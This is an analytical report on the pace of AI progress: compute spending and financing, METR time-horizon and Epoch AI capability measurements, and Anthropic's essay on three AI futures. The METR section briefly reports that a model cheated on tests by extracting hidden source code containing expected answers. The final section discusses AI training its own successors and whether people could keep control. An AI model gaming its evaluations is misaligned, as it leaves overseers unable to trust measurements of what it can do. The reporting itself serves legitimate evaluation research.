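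The projection centres on the computation used in the largest training run, which is also its hardest number to check. The largest run known to Epoch AI is still that of Grok 4, a 2025 model, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If the trend has held, some developer should have done a run four or five times larger by mid-2026, but the leading companies no longer publish enough to show whether one has.

### The money

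*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They planned to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion over the whole year and had spent over $515 billion by the end of September. That leaves about $205 billion to $225 billion for the fourth quarter, roughly the same as in the third. Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late, a sign of a supply bottleneck more than of weak demand.

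These companies are running out of their own cash to invest. Epoch AI calculated that capital spending by the four and Oracle was growing about 70% a year, and cash from their operations 23%. On those trends, spending would exceed operating cash around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle had already passed that point, but Microsoft would not reach it until 2028. All five remain profitable because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over its lifetime. However, they will have to borrow, issue shares or use up savings to keep spending on trend.

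Lenders were willing to finance AI compute, at least until the summer. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt raised for Anthropic's data centres and chips, much of it before the company's revenue took off. The chipmaker Broadcom agreed to cover part of the losses on most of this debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on the largest covered portion but wanted 8.5% on the uncovered part, which also ranks behind it for repayment. Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI compute. The Information reports the contrary view that capital is replacing compute as the main bottleneck.

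Revenue is the best argument for continued lending. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $105 billion a year by August, up from $30 billion at the start of 2026. Anthropic's growth has since slowed. Its revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, to $17 billion, after rising 144% in the second, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The company made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Its net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but came mostly from an accounting charge. A more serious concern is that Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion in future years, thirteen times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate.

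The main index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), attributed the worst day to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and the effect of the Democrats' midterm victory on data centre construction. Companies can still spend the cash they have, but lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares and may make lenders more cautious. Epoch AI's evidence on lending predates the drop in share prices.

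Voters added to the pressure. On 3 November, they sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents objected to utility bills, water use and air pollution.

### How large a change would cause a slowdown

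Capital spending is the most important of these indicators. Suppose that the world's stock of AI computing power triples in 2026, as it did in 2025, and that a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year, in line with the historical rate. The table shows how fast the stock would then grow in four cases, ignoring delivery delays and worn-out chips.

| Capital spending from 2027 | Growth in 2027 | Growth in 2028 | Growth in 2029 | All three years |
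|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 70% a year | 2.5 times | 2.3 times | 2.3 times | 13 times |
| Grows 23% a year | 2.1 times | 1.8 times | 1.7 times | 6.5 times |
| Stays flat | 1.9 times | 1.6 times | 1.5 times | 4.5 times |
| Halves, then stays flat | 1.4 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times | 2.7 times |

Spending would have to grow 70% a year to keep up with the 2.3-fold annual increase in Epoch AI's projection. For the four companies Fitzgerald tracks, that would mean spending about $1.24 trillion in 2027. If lenders lost confidence and spending could grow only as fast as the companies' own cash, the stock of computing power would be half as large after three years as projected. A two-thirds fall in the growth rate of investment would therefore be enough to cause a slowdown, even without a crash. Even if spending halved, computing power would still grow every year.

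Anthropic's revenue also has to keep pace with its compute spending, which has been growing fourfold a year, or 41% a quarter. Revenue is growing slightly faster, at 47% a quarter. If revenue growth fell to 20% a quarter while compute spending stayed on trend, compute alone would, within about ten months, cost more than the company earned, and Anthropic would have to cut back or rely more heavily on investors.

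Local votes against data centres would have less effect unless they spread. A developer who loses a vote can move the project to another town, though few sites already have permits and a large grid connection. If opposition delayed every new data centre by a year while new capacity was growing 2.5-fold a year, the capacity added in any later year would be only 40% of what it would have been, but growth would then resume at the old rate. The growth rate would stay lower only if the delays kept getting longer.

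The frontier companies will eventually face a limit even without a financial shock. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If their computing power quadruples every year while the world's triples, a 20% share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the whole industry. Epoch AI calculates that to keep growing fourfold, capital spending would then have to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion. It thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

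### From funding to capability

A cut in funding would take a while to show up in what models can do. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long different investments take:

| Investment | Time until it is ready |
|---|---|
| Chips for an existing data centre | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or its power plant | 2 to 3 years |
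| A new advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

A developer then needs several months to train and test a model. For the large data centres that matter most at the frontier, the total lag is two to four years. Anthropic's buildout, announced in November 2025, is at the quick end of that range. Lenders expected to have paid out about $24 billion of the $34.5 billion for its chips by summer 2027. If funding stopped at the end of 2026, the main effect on capabilities would therefore probably come in 2028 or later, although developers short of money could cancel chip orders and experiments much sooner.

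The lag may slow growth, because investors who have to wait longer to see whether one project pays will take longer to fund the next. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to lead times, enough to delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. This is hard to reconcile with the steady trend in *AI in 2030*, although developers could keep training runs on trend for a year or two by giving them a larger share of their compute. In 2026, Anthropic's lenders did not wait to see returns, which is some evidence against the slower forecast. Builders can also work much faster than usual, as xAI did when it finished the first phase of its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

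### Growing inputs, falling returns

None of this shows that more compute will keep producing better models. Developers could use a thousand times as much compute and get models that are only slightly better, which was the fear in the debate about whether scaling had hit a wall.

Epoch AI says that people mean different things when they claim scaling is hitting a wall. Some mean that the relationship between compute and prediction error has broken down, but there is hardly any public evidence of this. Others mean that better prediction no longer leads to better results on useful tasks. Against this, Epoch AI points to GPT-4.5, which scored about 20% higher than GPT-4o on difficult science questions and 26% higher on a mathematics test. Across many models, a tenfold increase in compute had typically given gains of 14% and 19%. Some people mean that scaling is getting more expensive and difficult,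 which Epoch AI accepts. Others argue that letting models reason for longer has made larger training runs unnecessary, but Epoch AI responds that a better-trained model also gets more out of the same amount of reasoning.

The reply is reasonable but not conclusive. Across models, training compute accounts for only about 45% of the variation in scores on those science questions, so other factors matter a great deal. But since the report came out, the surprises have mostly been about AI doing better than expected. Epoch AI gave autonomously proving a substantial new theorem as an example of a task on which scaling had not yet helped much. By August 2026, according to Epoch AI, 6% of new mathematics preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution. In November, according to Understanding AI, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, though with some human guidance.

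*Slowdown After 2028*, an essay by an outside critic, argues that funding can't grow at the present pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Human-written text would run out at around the same time, and training models to reason might mostly bring out abilities they already had. Repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute would then take until about 2050. Revenue in 2026 makes commercial success look more likely, but it is weak evidence about the next generation of models. You and Bye expect revenue would keep growing for a while even if progress stopped tomorrow, as more people adopted existing models.

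Falling returns would therefore take time to slow the growth of inputs. If larger models stopped improving in 2027, revenue might rise for another year or more, and builders would still be finishing data centres that investors had already funded. Compute could stay on Epoch AI's trend until 2029 even though capabilities had already flattened.

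## METR and Epoch AI measurements of the pace of progress

AI progress has sped up on two of its most closely watched measures, METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's capability index. In November 2026 METR found the time horizon doubling every 3.6 months, about twice as fast as the trend it first reported. Epoch AI's index has risen roughly twice as fast since 2024 as it did before. But the evidence comes mostly from software and mathematics, and it doesn't show whether progress is still accelerating or has settled at a faster rate.

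### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon. The paper used 170 automatically scored tasks, mostly in software. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a developer a few seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies takes about eight hours.

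METR then timed professionals with about five years' experience on the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours, and most of the professionals could earn bonuses for succeeding and for working fast. METR defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. Its researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks that had no usable human time.

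Each model attempts each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. Kwa and colleagues fit a logistic curve to the results. It gives the probability *p* that the model completes a task of length *t*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length *t* at which *p* is one half, and *k* sets how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer. The curve depends on the logarithm of task length, so an increase from 10 to 20 minutes counts as much as one from 10 to 20 hours.

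Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Those figures imply that *k* was about 1, in which case the model would complete 33% of two-hour tasks and 11% of eight-hour tasks. The same curve gives a 99% horizon of 36 seconds, though extrapolating that far is unreliable. Across models, Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

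Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The horizon doubled every 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The trend is more certain than any single model's horizon because the measurement errors are largely shared across models. If METR chose tasks that are easy for AI, it would overestimate every model's horizon by a similar factor, and the slope would hardly change.

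### From seven months to under four

| METR's estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | 7.0 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 4.3 months | 7 times |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 2.9 months | 17 times |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The last figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). Much of the fall from seven months to four in the often-quoted sequence of seven, four and 3.6 months comes from leaving out the slower years before 2023. When METR refitted the whole period since 2019 in January 2026, it still got about seven months. For models since 2024 it got 2.9 months, shorter than the November figure. The numbers fit a single change of pace around 2024 at least as well as they fit a steady acceleration that continued through 2026.

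The choice of tasks also affects the trend. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228. Its estimate of the original GPT-4's time horizon fell by 35%, and its estimate of GPT-5's rose by 55%. The ratio of GPT-5's horizon to GPT-4's therefore rose from 26 to 61, and the average doubling time between the two models fell from just over six months to just under five. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

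Some of the speed-up may come from tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, a range where Fithian found that progress was easy. GPT-4 had a time horizon of about four minutes in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of an hour in early 2025, so frontier models crossed this range in the same years that the horizon seemed to start growing faster. This can't explain the fast growth since then, because tasks longer than that get steadily harder as their length increases.

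Kinniment and colleagues report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks. These horizons are probably not comparable with those measured on the old tasks, such as the 12 hours that the UK government gives for February 2026. Comparing the two figures would imply a doubling time of nearly eight months and suggest that progress had slowed sharply.

A 27-hour time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would reach one month of working time (167 hours) in about September 2027. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues projected that AI would reach a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031.

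### Why progress is getting harder to measure

METR is running out of tasks that models fail, and it can measure a model's time horizon well only when some tasks are too hard for the model. In January 2026, METR said the newest models could already do most of its tasks. By November, they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

Timing people on longer tasks takes more hours of work. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work, more than all the timing for the original study. The actual total would be higher, because only about half of the attempts at tasks of a minute or more succeeded in that study.

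Cheating by models also makes their time horizons harder to estimate. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts (METR, 2026). OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's summary before publication.

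A computer also can't score some of the most important research skills, so Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues see models improving on work that is hard to score, but they cannot give a doubling time for that improvement. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

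### Epoch AI's index and the break of 2024

Epoch AI's capability index avoids some of these problems because it doesn't need human times. In essence, the method gives every model an ability *θ* and every test a difficulty *b* and a slope *a*, and predicts the model's score as

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

A computer adjusts these numbers until the predictions match the models' actual scores. This puts an old model tested only on easy benchmarks on the same scale as a new one tested only on hard benchmarks, as long as models in between were tested on both. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

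Epoch AI calculates that the highest score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. These rates may change slightly because the index moved to a new statistical method in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up by comparing eight kinds of curve, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. Because a more flexible curve always fits past data at least as well as a simpler one, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data only and checked how well it predicted models released over the next six months. It then added one more model to the early data and repeated the test. Epoch AI also checked that the result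 didn't come merely from companies releasing models more often.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and a combined score from mathematics benchmarks. Two straight lines fitted these measures best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, from a coding test called WeirdML, fitted a single straight line. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained for. But it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the data might not show a real change.

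Several curves that keep bending upwards, including a hyperbola, predicted nearly as well as the pair of straight lines. The lines imply that progress will stay at its new rate, while the hyperbola implies that it will accelerate without limit. The analysis is therefore good evidence that progress has sped up since 2023, but it can't show whether progress is now steady at the higher rate or still accelerating.

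The date of the break is also uncertain. Epoch AI's separate analysis put it in April 2024 for the index and October 2024 for METR's horizon, which grew 40% faster from then on. If the April date is right, reasoning models can't have caused the change, because they were released five months later. But with so few leading models a year, the estimated date could easily be off by five months. Epoch AI also acknowledges that real accelerations may be gradual, in which case the break has no exact date.

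Reasoning models are still the most likely cause, but several things changed around the same time. Developers did more reinforcement learning, gave models more compute for answering and trained them to write out their reasoning. Epoch AI doesn't try to separate these effects.

In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues instead that the 2024 speed-up was in OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's sped up only in late 2025, also by a factor of about two. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR puts this second speed-up at 1.9-fold and thinks AI's help with research probably caused much of it, though METR has no decisive evidence. nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic got the gains from large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did. If so, each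 company has changed pace once, and there is no need to suppose that AI is already speeding up its own development. Public scores can't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same curve.

### How the choice of scale decides the answer

Suppose a company releases five models, eight months apart. Each scores 10 points higher than the one before on an index like Epoch AI's and can do tasks four times as long. The last column shows how many eight-hour tasks each model would complete, calculated using METR's formula with *k* = 1.

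| Model | Index | Time horizon | Eight-hour tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 130 | 15 minutes | 3% |
| B | 140 | 1 hour | 11% |
| C | 150 | 4 hours | 33% |
| D | 160 | 16 hours | 67% |
| E | 170 | 64 hours | 89% |

Progress on the index is perfectly steady. Measured in hours, it is accelerating, because each model adds four times as many hours as the one before. On a benchmark of eight-hour tasks, progress speeds up and then slows down, with gains of 8, 22, 33 and 22 percentage points.

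Epoch AI's analysis uses the logarithm of the time horizon, so it counts a constant doubling time as steady progress. The right unit depends on the purpose. An employer deciding which jobs to hand over to AI may care about hours, while a forecaster looking for a change of trend will find logarithms easier to use.

A sudden break in the pace of progress depends less on the choice of scale than a gradual curve does. A smooth conversion from one unit to another can bend a straight line, but it can't create or remove a sudden break. If the speed of progress on the index doubled overnight, it would double on the time horizon at the same moment. A clear break on both measures would therefore be better evidence of acceleration than an upward curve on one. The data are too noisy to show whether the 2024 change was a sudden break or a gradual curve.

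This reasoning assumes that the two measures track the same thing. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures for 13 of its models on log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first phase of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Epoch AI's index and a similar one that METR uses show no such break in trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

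Part of the explanation is that log-perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He considers it an excellent research tool but an incomplete measure of capability. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that log-perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. METR's time horizons grew more than 60-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-5 alone, so log-perplexity misses most of the progress of those years. METR researchers have since hypothesized that models also differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

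The sudden fall may also be temporary. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the delayed improvements all at once. If so, the new rate would not last. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

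### How far the results apply to real work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people often share METR's graph as evidence that AI may soon replace much of the office workforce. That inference assumes that tasks chosen because they are easy to score resemble ordinary work, which several critics doubt.

Kwa and colleagues rated METR's tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether a task was novel or had to be done in real time with others. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Among tasks of the same length, models' success rates were about 8 percentage points lower for each additional point of messiness. But success rates rose just as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the cleaner half. This suggests that METR's measurements overstate what AI can do in practice more than they overstate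 how fast AI is improving. The result does not extend to work as messy as research, because no task in the set was that messy.

METR's time horizons also depend on whose working time is used to measure the tasks. On a few real problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, mostly because the contractors had to learn how it worked. AI succeeded as often as the contractors' times predicted. If the same ratio held for other work, a 27-hour horizon would correspond to about 1.5 to 5.5 hours of work by someone who knew the project well.

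*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the gap is far wider. Naam converted Epoch AI's index into METR's units and got a frontier horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. That is 133 times the horizon Naam estimates from OpenAI's data on its researchers' actual work, so the latter would be about 12 minutes. The conversion seems to exaggerate the gap. Naam's comparisons are for 80% success, and if the 26.7 hours is for 50%, the 80% figure should be about five and a half hours. That is still 27 times as long as 12 minutes, close to the ratio of 33 that Naam gets by comparing the same models in both settings.

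Some of the remaining gap may exist because researchers give agents vague or impossible tasks, which METR's set excludes. Naam's more serious claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October 2026. If that continued, METR's graph would overstate how fast AI is improving as well as how capable it is. Four months is too short to establish a slower trend.

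In a small test, Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its staff's real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Uncertainty in the human times affects the horizons much more than the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to account for failed human attempts and for tasks that few or no people had completed. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. Multiplying all task lengths by the same number changes every horizon by the same factor, so the slope of the trend stays the same.

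The exception would be an error that grows with task length. If METR gave its longest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and METR would underestimate the speed of progress. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

METR accepts much of the criticism. It calls its confidence intervals "still very wide", though doubling the number of long tasks narrowed them. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper bound fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. The tasks added in November address the shortage of long and open-ended work, but most of the work METR can measure precisely is still software.

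### Whether AI makes researchers faster

A model that can do longer tasks does not necessarily make the people who use it faster. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, by 19% according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*. The result is now out of date, since the best models of the time had time horizons of only about an hour. But the trial is still a reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up, including the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in 2026.

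METR has been looking for other ways to measure uplift. In a February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) mentions automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts, which could show how much time the agents save without requiring anyone to work without AI.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Each was randomly assigned to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

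Keeping the task the same avoids a problem with measuring uplift in everyday work, where people with better AI take on different projects. But the pilot measures the gain from one model to the next, not the gain over working without AI. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast on this task as they would be without AI, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast. The task also suits AI unusually well, because an agent can try an idea, time the script and see at once whether it helped. Researchers deciding which experiment to run rarely get such quick feedback, so their uplift is probably smaller.

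## Anthropic's three possible futures

In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and company co-founder Jack Clark that describes three possible futures for AI. In the first, progress stalls, which they think is unlikely. In the second, gains compound while people still choose the direction, and they think the evidence points this way. In the third, which they consider plausible, AI builds its own successors. To support this, they published data on how Anthropic's staff use its model, Claude. By spring 2026 Claude was writing most of the company's code but was still worse than good researchers at deciding what to try next. The data are much weaker evidence of how fast the models themselves were improving. Anthropic tested that separately and found that AI had less than doubled the pace of improvement, though METR later thought the pace might already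 have doubled.

### The three futures

In the first future, progress stalls while today's AI keeps spreading. This might happen because larger models bring smaller gains, or because chips, electricity and grid connections run short. Favaro and Clark also suggest that more compute and data may never produce the judgement of a great researcher, in which case developers would need a new idea as important as the transformer. People would still run the work, managing teams of AI agents, and a company of 100 could increasingly do what once took 1,000 people. A lot would change even if capabilities froze. In the first weeks of an Anthropic security project, its Mythos Preview model found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software, faster than people could fix them.

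Favaro and Clark include this future "for completeness". They consider it unlikely because they have not yet seen progress slow on any measure. However, steady growth so far is weak evidence that progress won't stall later.

In the second future, AI does most of the work of developing AI, while people set research directions and judge the results. The gains compound, and a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Favaro and Clark think we are probably heading toward this future. They expect the parts of the work that have not sped up to limit the overall pace, and they think finding and fixing those bottlenecks may become an organisation's most important skill.

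In the third future, AI systems design and train their own successors, while people mostly oversee and verify the work. The pace depends on how much compute the systems have and how quickly they find more efficient methods. Favaro and Clark give no odds or date for this future. They are least certain whether people could keep control, because rare faults in a model's behaviour might compound from one generation to the next. They expect daily life to change more slowly than work in the lab, because even a very capable AI must wait to learn what a drug does over decades of use.

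The essay does not include a future in which progress continues at its recent rate. That could happen if AI did a growing share of the research while improvements became harder to find, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The essay also has no separate future for an ordinary slowdown, and Favaro and Clark discuss a deliberate one only as an option they would like the world to have.

### How much of the work Claude does

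By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Before the company released its coding agent in February 2025, the share was a few per cent. The 80% is probably an underestimate, because Anthropic cannot trace every line that Claude wrote, and some of the other lines came from automatic tools. But the share is a poor measure of speed, because coding is only part of an engineer's work.

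The eightfold rise in code per engineer measures output in lines of code, which is a crude unit. Anthropic gives two baselines, 2024 in one place and 2021–2025 in another. Output per engineer was flat until 2024 and climbed during 2025, so the two comparisons should give different results. A METR note argues that even if the figure is somewhat inflated, it makes an uplift of more than two plausible for Anthropic's researchers.

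Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. Without Claude, Anthropic would probably have left most of those errors unfixed, so the project did not bring its next model forward by four years.

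To try to avoid this problem, the survey of 130 research staff, whose median answer was a fourfold gain in output, asked them to consider only projects they would have worked on anyway. But they still had to guess how they would have worked without AI.

Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. A second copy of Claude judged each session and counted it as a success only if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. This is stricter than OpenAI's standard, which counted tasks where people had stepped in. In one session, Claude took about two hours to find an obscure setting that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, work that would normally have taken two or three days. But a Claude judge may overlook the same mistakes as the Claude it is judging, and Anthropic warns that changes in what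 staff ask for can affect the rates. The increase is good evidence that engineers need to correct Claude less often, but it does not measure how much sooner they finish projects.

### Tests of research skill

Anthropic gives each new model the same program for training a small AI and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The size of these gains depends on how inefficient the original program was, and Anthropic says they don't represent the speed-up in real training. But every model starts from the same program, so their results can be fairly compared. These results show very fast progress at a task with a fixed goal and an immediate score.

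In a harder test, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of this gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. The comparison is uneven because the agents had perhaps ten times as many working hours. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and how to score it. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

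The most direct evidence on research judgement comes from real sessions between January and March 2026. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked them to suggest the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's decision. It preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

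The test favored the models because the researchers' choices in this set had already proved unproductive, while nobody had tried the models' suggestions. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

The two results can be combined. If researchers choose badly in a share *w* of their decisions, the model's suggestion is better in a share

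0.64*w* + 0.20(1 − *w*).

The model does better in more than half of decisions only if researchers choose badly more than 68% of the time. If they choose badly a fifth of the time, it does better in 29% of decisions. These figures are rough, because Anthropic picked especially bad and good moments, and most decisions fall in between. But they suggest that Mythos Preview would have been a poor replacement for a researcher who was usually right. It could still be useful as an adviser if the researcher can tell which of its suggestions are good.

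The rise from 51% to 64% is about 17 more wins out of 129. Favaro and Clark call it an early signal, which seems about right.

### Can research do without good judgement?

Favaro and Clark argue that acceleration would compound even if Claude never learned to set the direction of research, because that takes up only a "single-digit fraction" of the work. They are responding to the objection that if choosing the right problems matters most in research, an AI that is good at everything else is only a capable assistant. They answer that ideas like the transformer come years apart, and that in between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which Claude is good at.

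Amdahl's law makes this doubtful. Suppose people have to do 5% of the work and AI does the rest:

| Speed of AI on its 95% | Speed of the whole |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.9 times |
| 100 times | 17 times |
| Unlimited | 20 times |

The first tenfold improvement in AI's speed helps a great deal, but all further improvements together add less than a factor of three. Unless judgement also improves, the argument supports a large rise in speed that then levels off. The gains keep compounding only if the human share of the work keeps shrinking.

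The second future requires the share of work done by people to become very small. If a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000, those people can do at most 1% of it. If the company does the work of 100,000, the limit is 0.1%. A company could escape these limits by taking on more work that needs little direction, but frontier research is unlikely to be that kind of work.

Incremental research also needs judgement. Favaro and Clark describe day-to-day research as largely a chain of decisions about what to do next, and models usually did worse at these decisions than researchers who had chosen well. Good choices become more valuable as experiments become easier to run, because Anthropic's staff already have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue, and every experiment still uses compute.

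Mythos Preview is a counterexample. Its benchmark scores rose well above the earlier trend, and Anthropic investigated why in its April 2026 system card, a report on the tests it ran on the model. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to specific advances by human researchers, who had little help from the weaker AI models available at the time. Techzine made a similar objection to the essay, arguing that people make the most important AI improvements.

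More boldly, Favaro and Clark argue that research judgement may be another skill that AI lacks at first and then learns, as it learned to explain jokes. If so, the human share could keep falling and the gains could compound. Models had not reached that point by September. METR tested Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) and found it especially strong at speeding up a training program, but below expert level on the two tasks that required the most judgement. METR concluded that the model probably could not reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

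### Code review

Code review is a more ordinary bottleneck that Anthropic had already run into. An engineer who spent an hour a day reviewing code in 2024 would need eight hours a day to read eight times as much with the same care. So engineers have to read less carefully, spend much more of the day reading, or let AI do some of the reviewing.

Anthropic added an AI reviewer that checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws. Anthropic tested it on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. People had missed all of those bugs, so the AI is clearly useful as a second reviewer. But the test did not measure how many bugs the AI would miss that people catch, and Anthropic would need to know that before replacing human reviewers.

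Code review should be easier to automate than choosing research directions, because bugs eventually become apparent. The share of work done by humans could therefore shrink in engineering well before it shrinks in research. This fits the second future better than the third.

### Clark's presentation and the response

Clark was more definite in interviews than in the essay. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, he said progress was "going to speed up in coming years", contrary to the popular view that it would hold steady or slow. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he put the chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. The essay says only that the third future is plausible. His forecast is compatible with the essay if the second future is a brief stage on the way to the third, but someone who read only the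 essay would not guess that Clark, a co-author, expected the third within three years.

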